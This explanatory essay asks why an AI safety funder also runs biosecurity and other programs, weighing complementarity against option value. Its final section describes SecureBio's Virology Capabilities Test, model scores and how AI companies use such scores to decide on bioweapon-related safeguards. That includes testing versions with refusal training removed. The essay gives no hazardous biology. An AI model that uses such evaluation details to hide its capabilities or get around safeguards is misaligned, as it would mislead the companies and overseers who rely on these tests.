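# Complementarity between AI safety grantmaking and expertise in biosecurity, forecasting and governance

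## Why AI safety funders also run programs in other causes

AI safety grantmakers give philanthropic money to people and organizations that try to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), also funds work on pandemics, malaria, farm animal welfare, housing and economic growth. Some of this work overlaps with AI risk. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, is the clearest example, because an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. Forecasting and policy work are other examples. An *adjacent cause* is a cause like these, which has its own purpose but overlaps with AI risk.

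A funder of AI safety might keep programs in adjacent causes for two reasons. The first is *complementarity*, which means that having one program increases what another achieves. Expertise from the other causes may make the funder's AI work better. The second is *option value*, the value of being able to change course later. If the funder's priorities change, it can quickly move money into a cause where it already has people. A funder that wants complementarity needs its biologists to help decide on AI grants, while one that wants option value mostly needs a team that could grow.

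### What grantmakers do and what they know

A grantmaking program is a team with a budget and a subject. Its staff find work to fund, evaluate it, and follow up after making the grant. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, grantmakers request proposals, search for promising work themselves, and help start projects where they see a gap. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) adds that they headhunt founders. Open applications are also useful. EA Funds, which makes mostly small grants, expects a good share of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request.

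A program officer can judge grants on lead poisoning by looking at the lead in people's blood, or in spices and paint, but nobody can observe a fall in the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe. For goals of that sort, Coefficient Giving (2025) relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. So in catastrophic risk, which includes AI safety and biosecurity, the funder depends especially heavily on what its staff know.

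Some of this expertise is subject knowledge. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger mentions that Katharine Collins, a program officer there, co-invented the R21 malaria vaccine as a graduate student. Some of it is contacts, both the people a grantmaker can call about an applicant and the people who think to call the grantmaker. The rest is judgment about people. Berger's example is MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, which got its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. Its first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100, and the program reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose a success to make his point, but the example does show how hard such judgments are, because whoever approved the first grant had almost no track record to go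 on.

Following up on a grant mostly means deciding whether to renew it and for how much. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity programs reports a $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. That is more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also press their stronger grantees to propose bigger plans.

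These kinds of knowledge do not transfer equally well between causes. Knowing how pathogens spread helps an AI grantmaker only with work that involves biology. A contact in a government department might be useful to both programs. Skill at judging founders would help in almost any cause, so a funder could also develop it by working in almost any of them.

Few people have any of this expertise. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that difficulty hiring technical grantmakers had held that program back, but also that the team had found surprisingly few excellent grants ready to make.

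### Coefficient Giving and its two funds

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from other donors. When it changed its name, it also turned its program areas into funds open to other donors.

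One of these funds is for AI (its full name is Navigating Transformative AI) and another is for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Coefficient Giving gives these figures for their recent growth:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

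The biosecurity budget was a little under a fifth of the AI budget, and both roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. According to a copy of the biosecurity program's page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the program had made more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million since it began.

The two funds share managers, including George Rosenfeld, who is deputy director over both, as Coefficient Giving noted when it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Shared management makes it easy for a biosecurity specialist and an AI grantmaker to exchange information, but it is weak evidence that they do, and weaker evidence that this improves AI grants.

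Large commitments to other causes continue alongside the AI work. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations for 2026 through 2028. The 2026 share is $1 billion, about the same as the expected commitments to AI work that year.

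### Worldview diversification

The funder calls this spreading of money *worldview diversification*. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of contestable beliefs about what matters morally, what the facts are and how change happens, which together favor one kind of giving. Diversifying means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seems plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

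Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's executive director, explained the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. He began with the case against diversifying. A philanthropist cannot go bankrupt the way an investor can, so there is no special reason to fear accomplishing nothing, and the obvious policy is to put all the money behind the best guess. Guessing right can make a huge difference. By his figures, a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages, while saving a year of human life through malaria prevention cost about $100. The campaigns therefore did some 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's, but no good if hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

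Karnofsky's argument for funding several causes depends on real uncertainty about which worldview is best and sharply diminishing returns within each. He guessed that for causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose this holds for ten causes, and that a given sum does 1 unit of good in each of nine and 5 units in the tenth. A funder with ten such sums does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good by putting them all into the best cause, and 5 + 9 = 14 by spreading them evenly. In this example, concentrating the money does more good once the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others, and Karnofsky accepted that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

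In 2016 he thought that tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade could likely fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. A decade later, the same funder is on course to spend over $1 billion in one year and reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Perhaps the field grew to absorb the money, or perhaps the funder now believes the stakes justify lower returns. Either way, diminishing returns in AI are a weaker argument for spreading money across causes than they were in 2016.

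Using worldview diversification to explain why an AI funder has a biosecurity program raises a further difficulty. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Its main argument for diversifying, drawn from moral philosophy, is that such views may share no common scale. But AI safety and biosecurity both belong under global catastrophic risk, so someone who cares about preventing rare, enormous disasters can compare them directly, at least in principle. Moral pluralism gives that person no reason to fund both, so the reasons have to be more practical.

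### Options and lessons

Karnofsky also gave practical reasons. The first was what he called capacity building: choosing causes, hiring people to lead them, and giving those people trust and autonomy once they have shown they can find good grants. Capacity in many causes has option value. He thought it very possible that in ten years a different worldview from the one he favored at the time would look much stronger than the rest, and the funder would then benefit from already having staff in place. This seemed to require only modest staffing, since he saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause and one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback, but rapidly diminishing benefits from adding more.

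AI risk is an example of such a change of mind. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a shorter version of the essay, mentions it as one of two causes that Karnofsky had come to find more promising. The funder had started work on AI risk in 2015 and could build on that later. But the trouble hiring technical grantmakers that Favaloro described came years after the program began, so having a program did not by itself allow the funder to expand quickly. The option to expand is worth less when the people needed to do it are hard to find.

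The other benefit, which Karnofsky described elsewhere in the essay, is that lessons learned in one area can improve work in another. He gave three examples. Crowded fields show what kinds of organization a neglected field might eventually need. Causes with quick feedback, such as criminal justice reform, let a funder learn from results, which catastrophic-risk work seldom does. Program officers from causes with different cultures can pick up one another's styles.

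Coefficient Giving still lists the two benefits separately, as "option value" and "cross-pollination of ideas". As examples of cross-pollination, it says that global health can inform thinking about biosecurity, and that knowing which institutions help a mature field makes it easier to support similar ones in a newer field. It adds that funders can't always know in advance which lessons will transfer. Good Ventures' short version kept option value but omitted cross-pollination, which suggests that cross-pollination was never a major reason for working in several causes.

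Most of these examples concern how to be a good grantmaker, which is a weaker claim than complementarity between AI safety and biosecurity in particular. A funder could learn to be patient with young organizations from housing policy or from another foundation, so that lesson supports having some other program, but not biosecurity in particular. Showing that AI safety grantmaking directly uses biosecurity expertise is more demanding. Open Philanthropy's AI program, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, lists a $37,000 grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to improve AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). Writing or judging a good biology test requires knowledge of biology, not just general grantmaking skill. However, the grant is tiny relative to the funder's budget, and it went to an outside group, so it does not show that the funder needed biologists of its own.

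### Four positions on adjacent programs

One argument for keeping adjacent programs is that they help a funder's AI work. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team came close to this argument in a 2026 call for proposals, where it warned that AI could lower the barriers for people pursuing novel biological weapons. That warning is a reason to think AI progress makes biosecurity more important, but it doesn't show that a biosecurity team improves AI grants. A funder could accept it and still run the two programs separately. The programs are complementary only if the biosecurity staff know something the AI staff need and share it in time to change a decision.

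The second position, which Karnofsky's 2016 essay set out and Good Ventures repeated, is to keep the programs as options in case priorities change. This has the advantage of not requiring any exchange between teams. But keeping a program in an adjacent cause as an option is useful only if priorities move toward that cause, and for several years this funder's priorities have moved toward AI.

A third view is that a funder should keep a program only if the program's own results justify it. Berger comes closest to holding this view. He writes in the letter that the funder has historically worked in a "marginalist" way, meaning that an extra dollar should do about the same good in any fund, and where it does not, money should move to the fund with the higher return. A rule like that can lead a funder to close a program, and Coefficient Giving did close its Forecasting Fund in 2026. But Berger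 does not fully hold the view. With nearly every budget rising, he wants staff to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on taking charge of whole problems, and he praises Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program, among others, for doing so. A strict reading of the rule would also miss the benefits one program brings to another. If a biosecurity officer spends a week improving an AI grant, the benefit is counted in the AI fund's results.

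The last position is that a funder should concentrate on AI and pay for outside advice when a question needs it. Such a funder has no *standing program* in other causes, meaning a permanent internal team with its own budget and specialist staff. Funders that work this way are easier to find than funders that argue for it.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* supports work on AI risk, typically with grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and for now excludes biosecurity and nuclear projects except where they overlap with AI. Funders can buy advice through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which they can defer to outside evaluators. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate to them and the platform takes another 3%, so a funder who gave away $10 million this way would pay $200,000 for evaluation and $300,000 for the platform. Funders can leave the platform at any time, an option they don't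 have with a standing program.

Whether advice bought from outside experts is good enough depends on the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the program, including who else would have supplied the expertise. An in-house team adds less if SecureBio's biologists will answer an AI funder's questions anyway. But Berger reports that after several of Coefficient Giving's AI strategy researchers left in 2025, he felt a growing need for staff who could turn outside research into grantmaking plans. In his experience, there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan. He was writing about AI researchers, though the same could well be true of biologists.

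Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy and civil society, that Good Ventures chose to build a separate organization with GiveWell instead of hiring its own foundation staff, and that she always meant other donors to share it. For Good Ventures, then, all of Coefficient Giving's expertise comes from outside the foundation. Those other donors now affect which programs exist. Partners may back a single fund, and Coefficient Giving has said it is comfortable if the resulting split differs somewhat from what it would consider best. A biosecurity fund could therefore grow because a donor cares about pandemics, whether or not it helps the AI team.

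## How to tell complementarity from option value

A company may run two businesses because each makes the other more profitable, or because it can move people and equipment between them when markets change. Economists have defined both reasons precisely, and much of what they have learned about companies also applies to funders, with some adjustments.

### A definition of complements

This general idea of complementarity goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott began the mathematical theory in the 1960s. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this kind of mathematics in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain the shift from mass production to flexible factories.

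Write V(A,B) for the value, before costs, of running an AI program and a biosecurity program together. V(A) and V(B) are the values of each alone, and V(neither) is the value of running neither. The definition that Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give requires that adding A does at least as much good when B is already there:

V(A,B) − V(B) ≥ V(A) − V(neither)

Moving everything to the left gives

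V(A,B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither) ≥ 0

Two programs are complements if the good they do together, minus the good each does alone, plus the good done with neither, is greater than zero. Some definitions also allow the sum to equal zero, but for funders it makes more sense to require a positive number, because at zero the programs have no effect on each other. Suppose the AI program does 100 units of good alone, the biosecurity program does 8 alone, both together do 113, and having neither does 0. The sum is 113 − 100 − 8 + 0 = 5, so the programs are complements, and 5 is the size of the effect.

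Costs cancel out of the sum if running both programs together costs the same as running them separately, so two programs can be complements even if one is a poor use of money. If the biosecurity program cost 20 units, 8 units of its own results and 5 units of extra value would not justify keeping it.

The sum is also the same whichever team helps the other. If AI grantmakers taught the biosecurity team how to judge a software project, that would raise the sum just as much as a biologist correcting an AI grant. So a positive sum is not enough to show that biosecurity expertise improves AI work, and one also has to look at who helped whom.

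Milgrom and Roberts developed these ideas to explain the Japanese economy, arguing that its typical business practices made one another more effective. This helps explain why attempts to copy one or two of them abroad so often failed. A funder could make a similar mistake by hiring biologists but giving them no part in AI decisions.

The sum is very hard to measure. A funder that runs both programs can observe V(A,B), at best, and has to guess the other three values. The fact that some AI funders also fund biosecurity doesn't establish complementarity. Organizations choose what they do, and as the blog post *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (2007) explains, this makes it difficult to judge whether practices that occur together help each other. The post discusses *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998),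 whose test requires some outside influence on which practices an organization adopts, unrelated to the hidden benefits it gets from them.

Research on conglomerates shows how simple comparisons can mislead. *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy* (Klein and Lien, 2009) reviews studies that found stock markets valuing diversified firms below comparable specialists, which looked like evidence that diversification destroys value. Later studies found that firms that already had low valuations were more likely to diversify. Correcting for this shrank the discount substantially, and some corrections turned it into a premium.

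The practical way to tell complementarity from option value is to trace particular pieces of expertise to particular decisions. An experiment is unlikely, because a funder would have to close its biosecurity program at random and measure the effect on its AI grants.

### Why the expertise would have to be in-house

*Economies of scope* are the savings a firm makes by running several businesses together instead of separately. One source is resources that can't be divided, such as trucks. A firm whose products fill only half a truck can use the remaining space for the products of a second business. Knowledge is an extreme case, because using it in one business leaves just as much of it for another.

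David Teece, an economist who studied diversification in the early 1980s, asked why a single firm has to own both businesses. The firm with the half-empty truck could rent out the space. If two firms can write a contract to share the resource that saves them money, they can stay separate and still get the savings. Klein and Lien apply the same reasoning to complements. Every supply chain connects activities that depend on each other, but only some belong to one firm. When contracts are cheap to write and enforce, the diversified firm may do worse than the specialists, because it has more bureaucracy and gives its managers weaker incentives.

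Part of Teece's answer was that organizational knowledge is often useful in more than one line of business and often tacit, meaning that people can use it but have trouble writing it down. Such knowledge is hard to trade in markets. *Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm* (Teece 2003, a reprint of a 1982 paper) argues that firms diversify to avoid the high cost of trading the services of specialized assets.

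For an AI funder, the contract would be with a consultant. This works well for some questions, such as whether a biology test for AI models is realistic, because the funder can describe the task, set a price and recognize a good answer. It is harder to pay a consultant to notice a biological problem in a grant with no obvious connection to biology. The funder would not know when to ask, and could not easily check afterwards whether the consultant had been paying attention. Klein and Lien list both difficulties, contingencies that nobody can specify in advance and actions that outsiders cannot verify, among the main reasons contracts fail to capture the benefits of complements.

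The argument for in-house biologists is strongest when they give advice that nobody asked for. Such advice is also the least likely to be written down, which makes the argument hard to check.

### What makes an option valuable

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed their concept of option value in 1974 for decisions about wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. An owner can develop a piece of land now or wait. Development is permanent, and by the next period the owner will know what each use of the land is worth. Let D be the future benefit of the land if developed, P the future benefit if preserved, and E the average over everything that might happen. The option value of waiting is

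E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The left-hand term is what the owner can expect from choosing after learning the facts, and the right-hand term is what the owner can expect from choosing now, based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

Suppose developed land will certainly be worth 5, and preserved land is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0. An owner who must choose now would preserve it and expect 6. An owner who can wait to learn which value is right would preserve it if it is worth 12 and otherwise develop it for 5. That averages 8.5, so the option to wait is worth 2.5.

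Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result in 1994 by considering a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Say the factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now earns 1,100 on average, for a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up, making a profit of 650 half the time. Waiting is therefore worth about 295 today, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable. Economists call this kind of opportunity a *real option* because it resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

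Fisher showed that the two formulas have the same structure, although OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis cites later work that treats them as distinct but related. According to the guidance, an Arrow–Fisher option requires uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse, and an opportunity to learn more.

A funder can move money at any time, but closing a program is hard to reverse because the team's contacts and knowledge of the field are lost when it breaks up. The option value of keeping the team is therefore roughly the value of the head start it would give if the funder ever wanted to expand. By Fisher's reasoning, this value is zero if the funder will learn nothing new or would not act on what it learned. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that option value of this kind cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. A funder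 that defends a program as an option should be able to say roughly what it might learn and what it would then do.

While they wait, the landowner and the firm in these models lose only what they would have gained by acting sooner, but a grantmaking program also has to pay for its team every year, which is a reason to keep the team small. In a related result about companies, Abel, Dixit, Eberly and Pindyck conclude in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the chance to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the chance to pull out raises it.

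### Sharing now and moving later

The literature on diversified firms covers both reasons together. Sakhartov distinguishes them most plainly in *Investigations into redeployability of corporate resources*. A firm can share resources across several markets at the same time, or withdraw them from one market and move them to another.

When the snowmobile business collapsed in the early 1970s, many of the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier's competitors went bankrupt or sold up. Bombardier moved some of its resources to public transportation, which was doing better at the time and was similar enough to keep the cost of moving down (Sakhartov, 2016, *Economies of Scope, Resource Relatedness, and the Dynamics of Corporate Diversification*). It also stayed in the snowmobile business until 2003.

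The two benefits can exist in the same firm. Sakhartov and Folta modeled them together in *Resource Relatedness, Redeployability, and Firm Value* (2014) and found that the ability to move resources adds value beyond the gains from sharing, by an amount that depends on uncertainty. Their second paper, *Getting beyond relatedness as a driver of corporate value* (2015), examines what makes a move worthwhile. Similarity between businesses lowers the cost of moving resources, but the firm also needs a business where those resources would earn more.

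In *Resource relatedness, redeployability and firm value*, a classroom exercise by Sakhartov, students estimate the value of being able to redeploy resources by valuing a firm with and without that ability and taking the difference. A funder could make the same comparison by estimating how much good it would do after a change of priorities if it already had a team in place, and how much if it had to start from nothing.

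Complementarity and option value are easy to confuse. Sakhartov's 2016 paper points out that when a firm moves only part of its resources to another business, the result looks like sharing because both businesses now use them. Similarly, a biosecurity officer's transfer to the AI team is option value, though it might look like complementarity. The funder has moved someone to a cause it now prefers, and the AI team would keep the benefit even if the biosecurity program closed the next day.

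A written analysis can inform any number of grants, but a biologist who spends a day on an AI grant has one less day for pandemic grants. The formula for complements accounts for this tradeoff, provided that V(A,B) includes the loss to pandemic grantmaking as well as the gain to AI grantmaking.

Levinthal and Wu (2024), in *Corporate Strategy*, give a rule for what to do with a resource when circumstances change. The firm compares three figures and chooses the largest:

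- the value of the resource where it is now
- its value elsewhere in the firm, minus the cost of adjusting
- its value in another firm, minus the costs of adjusting and of making the deal

Money and electricity will usually be worth more outside the firm because they have so many possible uses there. Experienced staff may be worth more inside, where they know their colleagues and how things get done. But Levinthal and Wu argue that these ties make it hard to tell what someone's best new use would be, since that use has no market price and managers mostly see what their own unit measures. The same problem applies to a biosecurity officer's help with AI grants, and even a manager in charge of both teams has to estimate its value by judgment.

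### A worked example

Suppose the biosecurity program from the earlier sum, which does 8 units of good on its own, uses money that would do 10 units elsewhere. A funder looking only at the program's own results should close it. But if the program also adds 5 units to the AI work, it does 8 + 5 − 10 = 3 units more good than the money would do elsewhere.

Now suppose that consultants could deliver 4 of those 5 units for a fee of 3. Hiring them and closing the program would give a net benefit of 4 − 3 = 1. The program is still the better choice, although it costs more than three times as much, because its biosecurity results are worth most of that cost. In effect, the funder pays 2 for AI help worth 5. The consultants would match the program only if their fee fell to 1.

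They would also match it if the fee stayed the same and the program's own results fell from 8 to 6. So even an argument about helping AI work depends a good deal on the quality of the biosecurity grants.

Suppose instead that the program never helps the AI team, and its only extra benefit is the option of having a team ready if priorities shift toward biosecurity. There is a 10% chance of that shift, and a ready team would then be worth 30. This option adds 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the program's net benefit is 8 + 3 − 10 = 1. But the funder could keep a skeleton team, perhaps one full-time specialist with some part-time help, at a cost of 2. If that preserved the whole option, its net benefit would also be 1 (3 − 2).

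| | Own results | Help to AI work | Option value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program judged on its own results | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Program that helps AI work | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Consultants | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Program kept as an option | 8 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Skeleton team kept as an option | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The skeleton team's result depends on how fast it could grow. If it could capture only two-thirds of the gain, its option value would be 2, so it would break even and the full program would do better.

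### When each reason pays off

Complementarity and option value differ in when they benefit the funder. While AI remains the priority, the biologists improve AI grants every year, and the option to expand biosecurity goes unused. That option becomes useful when priorities change, and by then the funder may be making fewer AI grants for the biologists to improve.

A program can offer both benefits, but adding 5 and 3 would overstate their combined value. If help with AI grants is worth 5 when AI stays the priority and nothing otherwise, its average value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The program's net benefit is then 8 + 4.5 + 3 − 10 = 5.5, slightly less than the 6 one gets by counting the full 5.

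Evidence of complementarity is also poor evidence of option value, and vice versa. A biosecurity team might have improved dozens of AI grants but be unable to spend ten times its budget well, while another team might be ready to expand now but have never advised anyone working on AI.

Sakhartov's 2016 paper contains some evidence that complementarity and option value are separate properties. In data on US industries from 1976 to 2013, pairs of industries that used similar technology were only slightly more likely to use similar tangible assets. Sakhartov calls this evidence tentative, and it may not apply to philanthropic causes. Still, a forecasting program could have methods that are useful to an AI team but never be able to absorb much money.

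Staff can move more easily between AI and a cause close to it, but both may also lose their appeal for the same reason. In Sakhartov's model, a firm gains less from being able to move resources when its businesses do well and badly together, because one seldom has a large advantage over the other. If the firm has nothing to gain from sharing resources between businesses, it is most likely to stay in two when they are moderately related. When moving resources is almost free, it puts everything into whichever business is doing better.

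Biosecurity is fairly close to AI safety, so someone who has worked on one and knows the relevant officials and founders could probably learn to make grants in the other. But if AI turns out to be much less dangerous than the funder feared, AI-assisted bioweapons will be less of a worry too, which weakens the argument for biosecurity. Biosecurity would keep some of its value because natural outbreaks and attacks without AI could still happen. Malaria prevention would be a better hedge against being wrong about AI, though AI grantmakers would have much more to learn before they could work on it.

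In the worked example, suppose that half of the 10% chance of a change comes from learning that the worry about AI was mistaken, and that the gain in that case is 10 instead of 30. The option is then worth 0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 10 = 2, so the full program only breaks even.

### The best defense of option value

The worked example understates the case for option value in one respect, because it includes only one change of priorities, with a known probability and payoff. Much of the reason for keeping options open is that nobody can list all the ways priorities might change. Karnofsky argued similarly in 2016 that a worldview could turn out to be much better or worse than it appears, for reasons no one anticipated.

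A standing team prepares the funder for many such surprises at once. A new pathogen might appear, a government might suddenly ask for advice, or a discovery might make some neglected protection cheap. Each of these may be too unlikely for the funder to consider when it sets its budget. But ten unrelated surprises, each with a 1% chance and a gain of 30, are together worth as much as the 10% chance in the example. The funder also benefits from an option only if it learns that it should use it, and an active team is more likely than a skeleton team to notice that something has changed.

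*Stock market undervaluation of resource redeployability* (Sakhartov, 2018) shows that investors can undervalue a firm's option to move its resources when the move would be unique and hard for them to assess. Critics of a funder's smaller programs may underrate the programs' option value for similar reasons. The possible loss from keeping a program is also limited. In the example, keeping one that turns out to have no extra benefit costs the funder 2, and a surprise could be worth many times that.

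This argument supports a program in almost any cause. It gives no reason to prefer biosecurity to, say, nuclear security, or to have a team of thirty people instead of three. It is also nearly impossible to refute, since a program that has never been needed might be needed next year. It seems good enough to justify keeping a few knowledgeable people in each of several causes, ideally causes that would not all lose their appeal at the same time, but it is a much weaker reason for a large program in a cause close to AI.

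### Four questions

A funder cannot measure the values in these formulas directly, but four questions about a program's record would help it judge which reason applies.

1. Did people working on AI risk use the expertise? They might work for the funder, an AI company or a government.
2. Did it change a decision? Someone should have made, refused or redesigned a grant, a test or a safeguard because of it. Advice that confirms an existing plan may be reassuring, but it adds little.
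3. Who else would have supplied it? If consultants or university researchers would have given most of the same advice, the program deserves credit only for the remainder, and for any time or money it saved.
4. Did it need a standing program? A single hire, a fee or one grant to an outside group might have been enough. For a program that never affected AI work but could still be valuable as an option, the comparison is with a skeleton team.

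## Biology tests that AI companies use to decide on safeguards

Before releasing a new model, the leading AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists have to write these tests, and one of the most widely used comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that set out to prevent pandemics and later began to study AI. SecureBio's history shows how biosecurity expertise paid for by grants came to inform decisions about AI models.

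### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, an AI safety nonprofit, and researchers at MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC, and they released it in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the test's 322 questions are "Google-proof", meaning the answers are hard to find with a web search. Many questions describe what a scientist did in a failed experiment and what happened, and the test-taker has to work out the most likely problem. Seth Donoughe, one of the SecureBio scientists behind the test, said in Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that researchers already knew models were good at academic information but didn't know whether they could give detailed practical help.

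Virologists who had PhDs or were working toward them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested a model it released in September 2026. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods with both helpful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

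Thirty-six virologists took the test, answering questions in their declared areas of expertise, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own areas.

The strict scoring probably makes this gap look larger than it is. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 24% (0.75^5) of five-statement questions entirely right. Someone who is right 85% of the time would get about 44%. Those results are close to the virologists' average and o3's score, so a model that scores twice as high as the virologists may know only somewhat more.

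Even so, models have kept improving. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and the October version scored 33.6%. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, becoming the first OpenAI model to beat every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. But the virologists had worked alone, and in a real laboratory they could ask a colleague. The small grant mentioned earlier (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*) paid for a study of how experts do on the test when they work as a group.

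### From a score to a safeguard

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI company has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two such levels for biology. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

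A question-and-answer test can't show directly that a model has reached either level. OpenAI reasons that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting, so it tests how much models know about these. For the virology test, it sets a threshold of 31%, its estimate of the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. The virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so only about eight of the 36 did better.

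This line compares models with experts, while the threshold concerns help to novices, so linking the two takes judgment. Anthropic's October 2024 model was already above 31%, but the company did not add its stricter biological safeguards until it released Claude Opus 4 the following May. Anthropic said then that it had not established that the model crossed its threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as High. Both companies relied on a range of evidence, so neither decision can be credited to the virology test alone.

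The evidence that the test had a direct effect is strongest for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SecureBio and its partners sent their results to the major companies months before publication, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that xAI had added safeguards as a result. Chow reports only that xAI acknowledged the paper in a February 2025 memo and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as training its Grok model to decline harmful requests. Chow's more cautious account seems safer to rely on, because the Center for AI Safety helped make the test. OpenAI told TIME it had put new biological safeguards on o3 and o4-mini, but did not attribute them to the test.

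By the time OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it was using four tests to decide whether a model was High:

| Test | Maker | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
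| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI, with outside scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because models now refuse some of the questions, which can hide what they know. On that measure, Astra was above the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI would probably have done so without SecureBio's virology test, since Astra was also above the line on two of the other three. But OpenAI thinks those two tests may have become too easy to tell models apart, and it is considering retiring them. SecureBio's would then be the only remaining test on which Astra is above the line.

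None of this changed Astra's category. OpenAI concluded that the model should keep its High safeguards and used a separate set of tests to decide that it was not Critical. The virology score seems to have mattered more in 2025, when companies were deciding whether to add these safeguards, than it does now that they have them.

### What SecureBio's scientists add

SecureBio also tests some models before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio early versions of Astra, including one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Astra got the highest score SecureBio has recorded so far on the virology test, 57.8% excluding questions it refused. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about dangerous human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on very rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). It improved more at practical work on a computer. When asked to rebuild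 published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, a version without refusals averaged 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

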